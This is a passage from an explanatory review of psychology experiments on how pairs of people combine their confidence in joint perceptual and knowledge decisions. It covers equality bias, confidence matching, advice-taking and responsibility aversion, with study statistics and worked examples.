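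Fifteen pairs discussed their disagreements. Another 15 pairs wore earphones and communicated only by moving a marker along a line. The marker's side of the line showed which display a man had chosen, and its distance from the centre, up to five steps, showed his confidence. When partners disagreed, each saw the other's marker, and they took turns making the joint decision.

Pairs who talked were less sensitive than their better member, while pairs who used markers were not. The difference between the two groups was significant (t(28) = 2.61, p = 0.014).

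In a second experiment, both partners saw equally clear displays. Each condition had 15 pairs, except the one where partners exchanged only answers, which had 14. The results for pairs who only talked, and for those who exchanged only answers, came from the 2010 experiments. Here are the results of both 2012 experiments.

| Displays | What partners could use | Compared with the better member | Compared with weighted confidence sharing |
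|---|---|---|---|
| One always noisy | Talk | Worse (t = −2.34, p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| One always noisy | Markers | No significant difference (t = 1.42, p = 0.17) | Slightly better, not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Equal | Talk | Better (t = 5.38, p < 0.0001) | As good as predicted |
| Equal | Talk and markers | Better (t = 2.47, p = 0.026) | As good as predicted |
| Equal | Markers | Slightly better, not significant (p = 0.064) | Worse (t = 2.19, p = 0.04) |
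| Equal | Answers only | No gain | Worse (t = 5.91, p < 0.0001) |

With equal displays, talking alone worked best, and adding markers to the conversation made pairs less successful (t(28) = 2.54, p = 0.016). The researchers suggest that turning a feeling into a rating takes effort, which may have interfered with the discussion. Most pairs who only talked used everyday phrases such as "I was not so sure", and numerical scales came up in only one of 30 sessions.

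The researchers suggest that people who talk assume their partner is about as reliable as they are. This does no harm when it is true, but it leads to mistakes when one partner has a much worse view. On this account, the pairs with noisy displays lost accuracy partly because they treated each other as equally reliable, which is very close to equality bias.

They recommend talking when the weaker partner is more than 60% as sensitive as the better one, and using markers when the gap is wider. But the less similar pairs in this comparison all came from the experiment with added noise, and the more similar pairs from the one without it. Markers might therefore help with noisy displays rather than with every large difference in ability. The sessions also differed in length, with 128 joint trials when the displays were unequal and 256 when they were equal.

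### Deciding by touch

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) tested whether partners could share confidence by pushing against each other. They recruited pairs in Paris who weren't friends or colleagues and gave them a similar visual task. Both partners saw the same displays, so any difference in sensitivity came from the partners themselves. A curtain and headphones kept them from seeing or hearing each other. Each partner first answered privately by moving a handle left or right. If they disagreed, the researchers linked the handles so that each could feel the other's force, and the pair moved a single cursor to a joint answer.

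Moving a shared cursor is close to a physical version of weighted confidence sharing. Each partner pushes in one direction with more or less force, and the cursor's position averages their movements. As with a ratio, a partner can't tell from a push whether the other person is confident because of a clear view or a large error.

The results fitted the model well. Pairs whose similarity was above 0.4 outperformed their better members (t(13) = 3.94), and pairs below 0.4 did worse than theirs (t(4) = −9.89). The pairs' sensitivity didn't differ significantly from the prediction (p = 0.62). The fitted line for collective benefit had an intercept of 0.66 and a slope of 0.64, which means pairs would match their better members at a similarity of about 0.53. That is somewhat above the predicted 0.41, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates.

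The evidence that unequal pairs lost accuracy comes from only four or five pairs. Pezzulo and colleagues analysed 17 pairs, and their trial counts imply that four of them had a similarity below the threshold of 0.4. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply five such pairs out of a total of 19, so some of the reported figures must be wrong.

Pairs using linked handles took about 2.9 seconds on average to reach a joint decision, compared with about 13.9 seconds for five of the earlier pairs who talked. The partner whose answer won tended to push harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons against the other partner's 0.43. Early movement predicted the outcome even better. Once a handle had moved 5% of the way towards one answer, that answer won 88.5% of the time.

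That could mean confident people moved first, but speed may also have caused some of the mistakes. In unequal pairs, the joint movement started sooner than the members' individual movements had, while in similar pairs it started later. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the slower start may have helped similar pairs choose well. If so, unequal pairs may have lost accuracy partly because they decided too quickly.

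The experiment also weakens the case that conversation causes the losses of unequal pairs. These partners were strangers who couldn't speak to each other, yet the most unequal pairs did as badly as the model predicted. Markers may have helped the pairs in 2012 because they gave each partner a separate, visible rating, while linked handles blended the two partners' signals from the start.

### Pairs who smelled together

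Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to smell in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*. They gave 53 people standard clinical smell tests and brought 40 of them back about six weeks later as 20 pairs. In half of the pairs, the partners had similar ability and differed by an average of 1.5 points on a combined score out of 32. In the other half, a member from the top quarter worked with one from the bottom quarter, and they differed by an average of 6 points.

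Partners took two smell tests of 16 questions each. In one, they picked which of three scented pens smelled different from the other two. In the other, they identified a smell from four written options. They answered each question privately, then discussed it for 30 to 45 seconds before giving a joint answer. They received no feedback.

People's confidence was useful information to share with a partner. In private answers, each extra step on the confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by 1.69 when people picked out the odd smell and by 2.00 when they named a smell. Pairs also did better than the average of their two members, by about 1.6 points on the first test and 1.1 on the second, so they weren't just choosing at random when they disagreed.

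But the pairs did not reliably outperform their better members. Their advantage was about half a point on the first test, which was not significant (p = 0.212), and they had no advantage on the second. The title could give the impression that pairs gained despite unequal ability, but the study didn't find this. The individual differences that Yavuz and colleagues emphasise include the many ways people experience the same smell differently. According to their summary, matched pairs did beat their better members, but the main results include no separate test of those pairs, only a tendency for collective benefit to increase with similarity.

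Even this tendency depended on which scores the researchers used to measure similarity.

| Test | Similarity from the first visit | Similarity from the second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the odd smell out | Slope 0.71 (p = 0.018) | Slope 0.34 (p = 0.078) |
| Name the smell | Slope 0.08 (p = 0.71) | Slope 0.52 (p = 0.005) |

The first-visit scores provide better evidence because the researchers calculated collective benefit from the second visit. Measuring partners' similarity from that same visit can make the two correlate by chance. With first-visit scores, similarity predicted collective benefit on one test but not on the other.

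The slope of 0.71 isn't comparable to the slope that weighted confidence sharing predicts, even though the two match, because test scores aren't sensitivities. Someone who guesses which of three pens is different will get about 5 out of 16 right. Scores of 27 and 21 out of 32 have a ratio of 0.78, but the two people's sensitivities may differ much more than that. The study therefore doesn't test the 0.41 threshold. Its results are broadly consistent with the idea that similar partners gain more, but are weak evidence for this model.

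The smell study also didn't find that unequal partners were worse at settling disagreements, as the model implies. When one partner was right and the other wrong, pairs chose the right answer 72% of the time on the first test and 64% on the second, and how similar the partners were in sensitivity made no detectable difference. In the earlier table of imaginary pairs, weighted confidence sharing would get about 80% of disagreements right when the partners are equal and 71% when one has a fifth of the other's sensitivity. The study could easily have missed such an effect, because its pairs differed less than that and disagreed only about five times per test.

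### Missing information or unused information

Weighted confidence sharing and equality bias predict the same decisions in many of these experiments, because in both cases the partners add their signals with equal weight. The difference is that under equality bias the partners know, or could easily have worked out, whose perception is noisier, so equal weights waste information they have.

Both explanations fit the losses of very unequal pairs in the touch experiment and the rise in collective benefit as partners become more similar. Missing information is a better fit for the 2010 experiment with random noise, because neither partner was consistently worse, so the pairs had no lasting difference in competence to neglect. Still, a man who noticed that his display was unusually noisy could have told his partner.

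The 2012 pairs who talked had much more information about who was more reliable, because the same partner had the noisy displays throughout and both could see his mistakes after each trial. The pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues studied kept weighting each other's opinions almost equally even with a running tally of scores, which is hard to explain if they lacked only information about who was more reliable. Partners can also take reliability into account when they talk. *Does interaction matter?* found that they used the credibility of each other's confidence to guide joint decisions.

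A more direct test would be to tell partners before each joint decision whose display had been noisy. If missing information is the problem, they should give that person's opinion less weight and avoid the loss. It would be equality bias if they still weighted both opinions equally.

A pair can show equality bias and still beat its better member, so checking whether it does so isn't enough to rule out the bias. When one partner is 60% as sensitive as the other, equal weights give a collective benefit of 1.13, compared with 1.17 for the best possible weights. Correcting the bias would therefore improve the pair's sensitivity by only about 3%.

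Neither explanation easily accounts for the pairs who used markers in 2012. They exchanged a single signal, so they should have lost the same information as the pairs who talked. If they treated each other as equals, that should also have reduced their accuracy. The man with noisy displays may have felt unsure and kept his marker close to the centre. His ratings would then already have reflected the noise, so giving them equal weight would have done little harm. But this explanation holds only if he kept giving lower ratings than his partner throughout the session.

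## How partners' stated confidence converges

Two people can end up with equal influence without deciding how much weight to give each other. If they state the same confidence on average and follow whichever answer was given with more confidence, each will win a similar share of their disagreements, even if one of them is right far more often.

Suppose Emil and Jonas rate their confidence from 1 to 6. A 1 means a guess, each step up adds 10 percentage points to the stated chance of being right, and a 6 means near certainty. At first both men use the scale accurately. Over the six disagreements below, Emil, the better observer, averages 4 and Jonas averages 2. Then Emil starts rating everything one step lower and Jonas one step higher, so both average 3.

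| Accurate ratings (Emil, Jonas) | Whose answer wins | Matched ratings (Emil, Jonas) | Whose answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | Emil's | 5, 2 | Emil's |
| 5, 2 | Emil's | 4, 3 | Emil's |
| 4, 1 | Emil's | 3, 2 | Emil's |
| 4, 3 | Emil's | 3, 4 | Jonas's |
| 3, 2 | Emil's | 2, 3 | Jonas's |
| 2, 3 | Jonas's | 1, 4 | Jonas's |

The pair adopts Emil's answer in five of the six disagreements when the ratings are accurate, but in only three when they are matched. In the fourth row, Emil is 80% sure of his answer and Jonas is 70% sure of the opposite, so Emil has a 63% chance of being right, but with matched ratings the pair adopts Jonas's answer. Across the six disagreements, the pair can expect to get about 4.0 right with matched ratings, compared with 4.5 with accurate ones.

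Emil and Jonas still follow the higher number, which is the best rule for a pair with accurate confidence, and neither has given the other's rating too much weight. But a "4" from Jonas is now less likely to be right than a "4" from Emil. Psychologists use the term "confidence matching" for this drift of partners' stated confidence towards the same average level and spread.

### Pairs who could communicate only through ratings

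In *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) tested whether real pairs do this. Partners need some way to make their ratings comparable, because people mean different things by the same expression. In an online survey of 154 people, "absolutely sure" ranked above "sure" on average, and "sure" above "pretty sure", but the probabilities people had in mind for each phrase varied widely.

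Tracking how often a partner is right at each level of confidence is laborious, and the partner's use of the scale may change in the meantime. Copying how the partner uses the scale is much easier because it requires attention only to the ratings.

In Bang's first experiment, 30 pairs of male students in Tehran did the familiar contrast task with two displays. A screen separated the partners, and they couldn't talk. Each man privately chose a display and rated his confidence from 1 to 6. The computer then showed both responses, adopted the more confident one as the joint decision (or picked one at random if the ratings tied), and revealed who had been right. The men had to make the joint decisions as accurate as they could, but they could influence those decisions only through their ratings.

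Each pair did 160 trials this way, and each man also did 160 trials alone, seeing only his own results. A man's confidence rose and fell with his partner's confidence on the previous trial when they worked together (t(59) = 4.32, p < 0.001), but not when they worked alone (p = 0.85). Partners' average ratings were closer when they worked together (p < 0.001), and they used the six ratings in more similar proportions (p = 0.001). After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between partners' average confidence was 0.69 when they worked together and 0.28 when they worked alone.

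The partners' accuracy differed by 7 percentage points on average when they worked together and by 5 when they worked alone, so their confidence didn't converge simply because they had become equally good at the task. Average confidence was about the same in both conditions (2.94 together and 3.00 alone), so they hadn't all become more assertive to compete for influence either.

The comparison with working alone has one weakness, which is that ratings had no consequences in that condition, so the men had little reason to use the scale carefully. In the joint task, ties led to random decisions, so they had a reason to spread their ratings out. Two people who both do this will look more alike without copying each other. But this can't explain why a man's rating followed his partner's previous one, or why the correlation between partners rose.

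Two further experiments, each with 15 pairs of men in Oxford, tested whether the effect lasted. Both ran for 384 trials, and one replaced the six-step scale with a continuous one. Matching was about as strong as in Tehran. It weakened slightly on some measures over the longer session, but it persisted as partners learned more about each other. Neither experiment included trials in which participants worked alone, so the evidence that working together caused the matching comes from the first experiment.

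### When matching costs accuracy

Bang used a model of perception to calculate how accurate each pair could have been if the partners had used the scale differently. In the model, a man compares a noisy impression of the difference in contrast with a set of thresholds to choose a rating. Someone with a low threshold for a "5" says "5" on weak evidence. The thresholds follow from how often each man used each rating, so the amount of noise was the only number Bang had to fit. Bang then kept each man's noise fixed, moved the thresholds, and calculated how often the more confident answer would be right.

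Many patterns of ratings have the same average. For each average, Bang considered only the maximum-entropy pattern, which spreads the ratings as evenly as that average allows. A person who averages 3.5 then uses all six ratings equally often. A person who averages 2 uses each rating about half as often as the one below it, giving a 1 on 48% of trials and a 6 on 2%.

These patterns show how strongly average confidence affects influence. If Emil averages 3.5, Jonas averages 2 and their ratings are unrelated, Emil's rating is higher two thirds of the time, Jonas's is higher one sixth of the time, and they tie the remaining sixth. Emil therefore wins 75% of disagreements, counting half of the ties as wins. If both average 3.5, each wins half.

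In the simulations, equally accurate partners did best when their average confidence was the same, though if both always said "6", the computer would settle every disagreement at random. When one partner was more accurate, that partner needed a higher average, and the ideal gap grew with the difference in accuracy.

The real pairs didn't follow this pattern. Across all 60 pairs from the three experiments, the better members were slightly more confident than their partners, but this gap wasn't significantly correlated with how much more accurate they were (r = 0.16, p = 0.21). Pairs whose members were similarly accurate came closer to the best joint accuracy available to them (r = 0.68). The correlation was still 0.52 after Bang corrected for the smaller range of outcomes open to these pairs and for the idealised rating patterns.

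The possible losses in accuracy were moderate, with the best and worst combinations of average confidence differing by about 10 percentage points for the most unequal pairs and about 5 for the most similar. Unequal pairs also lose accuracy under the weighted confidence sharing model because a single signal can't carry all the information, whereas here the partners lose information by changing how they report the signal.

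### When matching helps

Matching can also help when the weaker observer is the more confident one. Suppose Jonas habitually states a confidence of 5, while Emil, the better observer, habitually states 2. Jonas will win nearly every disagreement. If both move to an average of 3.5, Emil gains influence he deserves, and neither man needs to know who is better.

To test both cases, Bang ran a fourth experiment with 38 men and women in a large computer laboratory in Oxford. Each did 200 trials alone and then 240 with each of four partners. The partners were computer programs, but participants believed they were other people in the room. Two programs had 50% more perceptual noise than the participant and two had 50% less. In each pair, one gave mostly low confidence ratings and the other mostly high ones.

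The participants were right about 71% of the time and had an average confidence of 2.8 when alone. The table gives the averages over the two groups of 19.

| Simulated partner | Partner's accuracy | Partner's average confidence | Participants' average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, unconfident | 65% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Less accurate, confident | 66% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| More accurate, unconfident | 80% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
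| More accurate, confident | 79% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Matching confidence raised joint accuracy when the less accurate member was initially more confident (t(148) = 4.42, p < 0.001) and lowered it when the less accurate member was initially less confident (t(148) = −2.06, p = 0.04). Participants matched more when it helped, closing the confidence gap with their partner by 0.43 points on average, compared with 0.18 points when it did harm. Bang concludes that people have some sense of when copying is useful.

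The averages in the table support this. Confident partners were about 2.1 points more confident than unconfident ones, but participants' own confidence differed by only about 0.6 points between the two, so the matching was far from complete. Participants were about 0.3 points more confident with less accurate partners than with more accurate ones, as they should have been. With the less accurate, unconfident partner, their average confidence moved away from the partner's.

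Most of the matching was therefore upward, towards confident partners. Individuals also varied a great deal. Some adjusted roughly as the ideal strategy required, some matched whoever they were paired with, and others tried to dominate every partner or let every partner decide. An average tendency to match doesn't mean the two members of every pair will have equal influence.

### Changed beliefs or changed statements

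Someone who raises a confidence rating from 3 to 4 may feel more confident or may only be reporting more confidence. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2024) tried to separate the two in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*. They ran two online experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, in which people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. In one of the second experiment's two sessions, participants judged colour instead.

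Participants rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and worked with two simulated partners, presented as past participants of about the same ability. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%.

On about a third of trials, participants didn't see their partner's response but could look at an easier version of the display before giving a final answer. This second look took extra time but carried no other penalty. People who feel unsure should want a second look more often, so the researchers used these choices as a sign of private confidence. Participants took a second look on about 39% of these trials, more often when their first answer was wrong (about 46%) than when it was right (about 36%).

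Participants did the task under two conditions, on different days. In one, they saw their partner's responses but got no feedback and made no joint decisions. Their pay depended on their own accuracy and on how well their confidence ratings matched it. The payment rule penalised the squared difference between the rating and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying "70%" and 0.25 for saying "90%", so honest ratings earned the most on average. In the other condition, participants got feedback after every trial, the more confident answer became the joint decision, and their pay depended on whether that decision was right.

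If a confident partner makes people feel surer, they should take fewer second looks. If it only makes them say they are surer, people who state 80% confidence should take more second looks with a confident partner than with an unconfident one. Both results appeared in the two experiments.

| | No feedback or joint decision | Feedback and joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher stated confidence was with the confident partner | 4.5 and 5.7 points | 7.4 and 7.5 points |
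| Fewer second looks with the confident partner? | A tendency (p = 0.09 and 0.10) | No (p = 0.25 and 0.41) |
| At the same stated confidence, did second looks depend on the partner? | No (p = 0.40 and 0.48) | Yes (p < 0.05 and p < 0.01) |

Stated confidence shifted in both conditions, and the shift was about as large as the difference in stated confidence between people's right and wrong answers. When people got feedback and made joint decisions, they seem to have changed mainly the confidence they stated rather than how sure they felt. At the same stated confidence, they took fewer second looks when their partner was unconfident, which suggests that they felt surer than they said.

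Without feedback, people also seem to have changed what they believed, but the evidence is weaker. The drop in second looks was only a trend in each experiment, although combining the two independent results with a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.02. The direct comparison between the conditions was significant in the first experiment and fell just short of significance in the second (p = 0.08).

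The two conditions gave people different reasons to match. Someone without feedback doesn't know how hard the task is, so a partner who is usually 92% sure is a sign that it is easy and a reason to feel surer of their own answers. People who get feedback after every trial already know how often they are right, so they learn little from a partner's confidence. But they now have a reason to adjust the confidence they state, because someone who usually says "75%" will lose nearly every disagreement with a partner who usually says "92%" and win most of them against one who usually says "67%".

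An unplanned order effect in the first experiment supports this explanation. Participants did the same dot task on both days, and the difference between conditions was larger for those who began without feedback. Those who began with feedback presumably knew how good they were by the second day, so they had less to learn from a partner. When Friedemann and colleagues used a different task on each day in the second experiment, the order had no detectable effect.

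However, joint decisions and payment also differed between the conditions, and either could have encouraged people to adjust their stated confidence. An experiment that gave feedback without joint decisions would show how much feedback mattered by itself.

The adjustments in this study were also mostly sensible. Participants were right on about 74% of trials and believed their partners were about as accurate, so neither partner should have won every disagreement. The results therefore show that people can keep their private confidence separate from the confidence they report to a partner, but they don't show that people give up accuracy to share influence.

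### Matching after a conversation

In Bang's experiments, partners rated their confidence in each answer before seeing what the other thought of the same question. Blanchard and colleagues measured confidence before and after partners communicated about a question, to see whether their confidence levels converged within a single decision.

Researchers screened 1,189 people for trait confidence, the habit of sounding sure or unsure about nearly everything, and recruited 210 students from the high and low ends. They formed 105 pairs, of which 35 had two confident members, 35 had two unconfident members, and 35 had one of each. The pairs met by video call and answered two-option general knowledge questions, such as whether "orthodox" means religious or conventional.

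Each person answered every question twice. In one condition, partners worked alone both times. In another, each saw their partner's answer and confidence for five seconds before answering again. In the third, they discussed the question and agreed on an answer, then separately rated their confidence in it.

Partners' confidence ratings moved closer together by 6.8 percentage points when they saw each other's answers and by 5.8 points when they talked, which was not a significant difference. When they worked alone, the gap barely changed (0.3 points). Partners' confidence can therefore converge without numerical ratings on a screen or any rule that rewards the more confident partner.

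But this kind of convergence has little to do with equal influence. Suppose Anna is 60% sure of an answer and Bo is 90% sure of the same one. If their evidence is independent and their confidence accurate, each should be 93% sure after hearing from the other. The 30-point gap between them closes because each has taken full account of the other's rating. Bang's partners, by contrast, made their ratings harder to compare before anyone combined them.

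Confidence matching did little to explain which pairs improved. When partners only saw each other's answers, those whose confidence converged more also gained more accuracy, provided that at least one of them was habitually unconfident. Each additional point of matching was associated with a gain of about 0.7 points in accuracy. But this relationship was not significantly stronger than among people who answered twice alone.

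When partners talked, confidence matching did not significantly predict improvement in any type of pair. Yet conversation produced the largest gains in pairs with at least one habitually confident member. Talking raised these pairs' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 or 6 when they only saw each other's answers. Pairs of unconfident people gained about 7 points from talking and 9 from seeing answers, but the difference was not significant. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that good arguments may account for much of the gains from talking.

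These comparisons rest on only 10 questions per test, which gave only rough measures of accuracy. The researchers dropped the other 12 because scores were unreliable. Each condition also had its own set of questions, and partners always saw each other's answers before the part in which they talked. The evidence that partners matched each other's confidence is much stronger than the evidence about how matching affected accuracy.

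The study is also a weaker test of mismatched partners than the screening suggests. Pairs of confident people had averaged 83% on the screening tests and pairs of unconfident people 54%, but on the questions that everyone answered alone, they averaged 72% and 68%. Partners in most mixed pairs probably didn't differ greatly in stated confidence, so matching could do little to bring them closer.

### Measuring bias after ratings have converged

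Matching can hide equality bias from a researcher who relies on stated confidence. In the example of Emil and Jonas, the pair follows the higher rating every time. A researcher who converts the matched ratings to probabilities and applies the log-odds rule will conclude that all six decisions were optimal, although two of them followed the man who was less likely to be right. A group of three could also have an equality parameter of 1, which means optimal weighting, and still lose accuracy because its members' ratings had converged.

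Meyen and colleagues compute their benchmark from the confidence that members state privately before each discussion. Discussing a question therefore can't affect the ratings for that question, but it can affect later ones. Bang's participants also gave their ratings in private, yet they still matched what they remembered of their partner's earlier ratings. The problem is probably small in the coin experiment, because its groups had only 12 trials together and the researchers rotated the evidence so that nobody had a lasting advantage. It could be much larger in a group with a lasting difference in competence.

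This problem affects Mahmoodi and colleagues' partner weight less, because they calculated the optimal weight from the correct answers. If Jonas's ratings had risen to match Emil's, the optimal weight for Jonas's opinion would have fallen below 1, and Emil would show a bias if he still treated Jonas's ratings like his own. Some of the equality bias in those experiments could therefore have come from how the men stated their confidence.

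A researcher can check for this by comparing each person's ratings with how often that person is right. After matching, answers that Jonas rates "4" would be right about 70% of the time, and answers that Emil rates "4" about 90% of the time. Jonas might have been overconfident before he met Emil, so to show that matching caused the difference, the researcher also needs ratings that both men gave while working alone.

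## Why members might even out influence

When partners of unequal ability treat each other as equals, the better one gives the weaker one's opinion too much weight, and the weaker one gives the better one's opinion too little. An explanation of equality bias has to account for both mistakes.

Suppose Emil should give Jonas's opinion 0.7 times the weight of his own, and Jonas should give Emil's 1.4 times the weight of his own, but both use a weight of 1. If people distrusted others and cut every partner's weight by 30%, Jonas would use a weight of about 1, but Emil would use about 0.5. If they distrusted themselves and raised every partner's weight by 40%, Emil would use about 1, but Jonas would use about 2. A motive that pushes both partners in the same direction can therefore explain why Emil gives Jonas too much weight or why Jonas gives Emil too little, but not both.

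The table shows what each proposed explanation predicts, and whether anyone has tested it as a cause of equality bias.

| Proposed explanation | Better member's weight for partner | Weaker member's weight for partner | Tested as a cause of equality bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People favour their own opinions | Too low | Too low | Yes, and it fails for better members |
| People avoid sole responsibility | Too high | Too high | No, only suggested |
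| People avoid conflict | Too high | Too high | No, only suggested |
| People want to include a partner and to be included | Too high | Too low | No, only suggested |
| People return the influence a partner gives them | Too high | Too low | No, but tested in advice-taking |
| People misjudge who is better | Too high | Too low | Yes, and the bias survived a running score |
| People know they might be wrong about who is better | Too high | Too low | Partly, by the same experiment |

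### Favouring one's own opinion

Research on advice finds that people listen to others too little, which seems at first to contradict equality bias. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. If they first say two cities are 100 km apart, the adviser says 200 km and they settle on 139 km, they have moved 39% of the way to the adviser's estimate, so their weight of advice is 0.39.

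Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, also calculated an average weight of 0.39, from 346 results in 129 samples with 17,296 participants (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). If the adviser is as accurate as the person taking the advice and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.39 means that people gave advice about 0.64 times as much weight as their own estimate.

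The true average weight people give to advice may be lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, as low weights appear to be missing from the literature. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

What people knew about the adviser made the most difference. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. With neutral descriptions, they moved further on subjective or uncertain questions (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%). Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference, although very few samples included children or people over 65. Paying people for accuracy had no separate effect once the analysis included the other factors.

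Whether 32% is too little depends on how good the adviser is. For independent, unbiased estimates, the best weight of advice is

adviser's share = own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

where each error is the typical size of a person's mistakes. An adviser whose errors are half as large as one's own deserves 80%, and one whose errors are twice as large deserves 20%. Someone who gave these advisers 48% and 32% would listen too little to the good one and too much to the bad one. That is the same pair of mistakes as in equality bias, even though both weights are below half.

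The meta-analysis shows that people can generally prefer their own opinion and still respond weakly to differences in quality. It can't show that people made both mistakes, because it groups advisers by how they sounded, not by how accurate they were. A "novice" may have been nearly as good as the participant.

The men in the contrast experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues seem to have shown both equality bias and egocentric discounting. Equality bias fits the mistakes of both the weaker and the better men, while egocentric discounting fits only the weaker men's. But each man also leaned slightly towards his own answer when he was the arbitrator.

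Hormone studies give some reason to treat the two tendencies as separate. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes earlier work with the same kind of task, in which testosterone made both members of a pair more egocentric. This corrected the better members' tendency to give their own opinions too little weight but worsened the weaker members' tendency to give theirs too much, and pairs gained less from working together.

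The researchers expected oxytocin to make both members less egocentric, which should also have reduced the benefit of working together, but they found no such reduction. Between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, better members became less likely to follow their partners and weaker members became more likely to, as would happen if equality bias had decreased. This result is only tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of one time window.

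The advice studies differ from joint decisions in ways that might matter. In 111 of the 129 samples, people interacted with advisers through a computer, and they met face to face in only two. The person taking advice usually decided alone, and Bailey and colleagues left out results from pairs and groups that decided together. People may be happy to ignore an anonymous adviser but reluctant to overrule someone who shares the result. Testing this would require the same people to do the same task with an adviser and with a partner.

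### Avoiding sole responsibility

Bahador Bahrami, senior author of the 2015 study, suggested that people share decisions evenly so that they also share the blame for mistakes. Bang and Frith tentatively raise the same possibility. In *Shared responsibility in collective decisions*, El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig argue more broadly that people often decide together to reduce the burden of individual responsibility, as well as to be more accurate. None of these suggestions is a test of whether responsibility causes equality bias.

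The best recent evidence on how responsibility affects confidence is a Zurich study, *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026), in which people judged which of two circles contained more dots. Participants first got to know three others through introductions and two team games, then worked alone in cubicles. On some trials a right answer earned money only for the participant, and on others it earned the same amount for each of the four group members. Participants also rated their confidence, under a payment rule that made honest ratings the most profitable whatever their attitude to risk.

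Participants were less confident when their answers affected the group, though they were equally accurate in both conditions. The drop in confidence was small compared with the effect of how easy the dots were to tell apart. It appeared both when the dots were visible for 0.7 seconds and when participants could look for as long as they liked.

Higher stakes alone didn't explain why people were less confident when deciding for the group. When Bao and colleagues quadrupled the payment for decisions that affected only the participant, people took longer but were no less confident. The effect also persisted in a version in which 108 participants learned whether they were right after each trial and saw a summary for each condition every ten trials. Their confidence became well calibrated when they decided for themselves, but they stayed underconfident when they decided for the group, and the gap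 didn't shrink over the session.

In another task, participants could hand the decision to a panel of experts that they knew was right either 70% or 90% of the time. They delegated to the 90% panel more often when deciding for the group, and their lower confidence was enough to explain the increase. Deciding for the group made no detectable difference to how often they used the 70% panel.

An arbitrator in a pair also decides for someone else. If responsibility makes him less sure of his own answer, he should adopt his partner's more often. This could explain why better members yielded too much, but not why weaker members yielded too little, since it would make them yield more as well. The delegation results don't fit well either. A better member's partner is less accurate than he is, so is more like the 70% panel than the 90% one, and responsibility did not increase delegation to the 70%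 panel.

Bao and colleagues found that responsibility mainly lowered people's confidence ratings overall, without making them worse at telling their good answers from their bad ones. If both partners' ratings fell by the same amount, the same partner would still be more confident, and the joint decision wouldn't change. For the drop to even out their influence, the arbitrator would have to lose confidence after learning that the decision was his, without also discounting his partner's earlier rating.

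People don't always want to give up responsibility. On average, the Zurich participants kept more decisions for themselves than was most profitable, including when they decided for the group. Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don't Know Better than I do*, found an even stronger preference for deciding alone. Their participants had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and could either watch the dots or see how other people had answered. In the first experiment, individuals were right about 67% of the time, while a majority of 20 people would be right about 91% of the time. Across five experiments, 64% of participants still chose to watch the dots. One explained that, right or wrong, they wanted the result to come from their own choice.

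People don't necessarily use a group to escape blame. In a study of shared responsibility described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, participants didn't disown losses more when they were in a group, though they did take more credit for wins.

Responsibility could still contribute to equality bias in some settings. In Zurich, people who felt closer to their group tended to lose more confidence when deciding for it, although the relationship was weak and not quite significant in the version with feedback. Friends might therefore defer to each other more than strangers do. An experimenter could test the effect of responsibility in the contrast task by paying both partners for some joint decisions and only the arbitrator for others. If responsibility matters, better members should yield less when only their own money is at stake.

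### Avoiding conflict and exclusion

Bang and Frith also suggest that treating everyone as equal may help a group avoid conflict. People do go along with others to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiment, students heard actors give the same wrong answer about which of several lines matched a reference line, and then had to answer themselves. Bang and Frith report that the students agreed with the actors about 40% of the time despite privately knowing better.

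A wish to avoid conflict should make both partners give way, so it has the same problem as the responsibility explanation. It would explain equality only if partners avoided conflict by taking turns to win. They would then tend to yield after winning the previous disagreement, however confident each partner was.

Bahrami's suggestions about exclusion fit better because they give the two partners different motives. According to the press release on Medical Xpress, a less competent person may want their opinion included in the decision so that they feel relevant, while a more competent one may not want to ignore their partner. These motives would make weaker members yield too little and better members yield too much.

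The researchers suggested this explanation but did not test it. A simple test would be to tell some participants that their partner is a computer program. A program can't feel left out, so better members should stop giving its answers too much weight. Weaker members might still want their own answers to count, which would suggest that the two motives are separate.

Some indirect evidence comes from the visual search pairs who showed equality bias after answering privately. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports that when these pairs negotiated an answer from the start, the more reliable partner rightly dominated.

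If people disliked dominating a partner, they should have avoided it in both conditions. They may instead dislike rejecting an answer the partner has already given. Someone who hasn't committed to an answer can say "I didn't see it, what did you get?" without losing anything. A less social explanation is that two private answers look like two equal votes, whereas in an open discussion the person who saw the target speaks first. The experiment shows that the procedure matters, but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

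### Returning influence

People also listen more to those who listen to them. This could even out influence without either partner intending to be fair. If Jonas often adopts Emil's answers, Emil may feel he should adopt some of Jonas's, and if he rarely does, Jonas may become less willing to adopt Emil's.

Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested this with students in Freiburg. Participants watched 91 dots flash one after another, marked where the first had appeared, and then saw a partner's mark. On some trials the participant could move their own mark towards the partner's, and on others they watched the partner do the same. Participants believed these partners were people in other rooms, but a program controlled every one.

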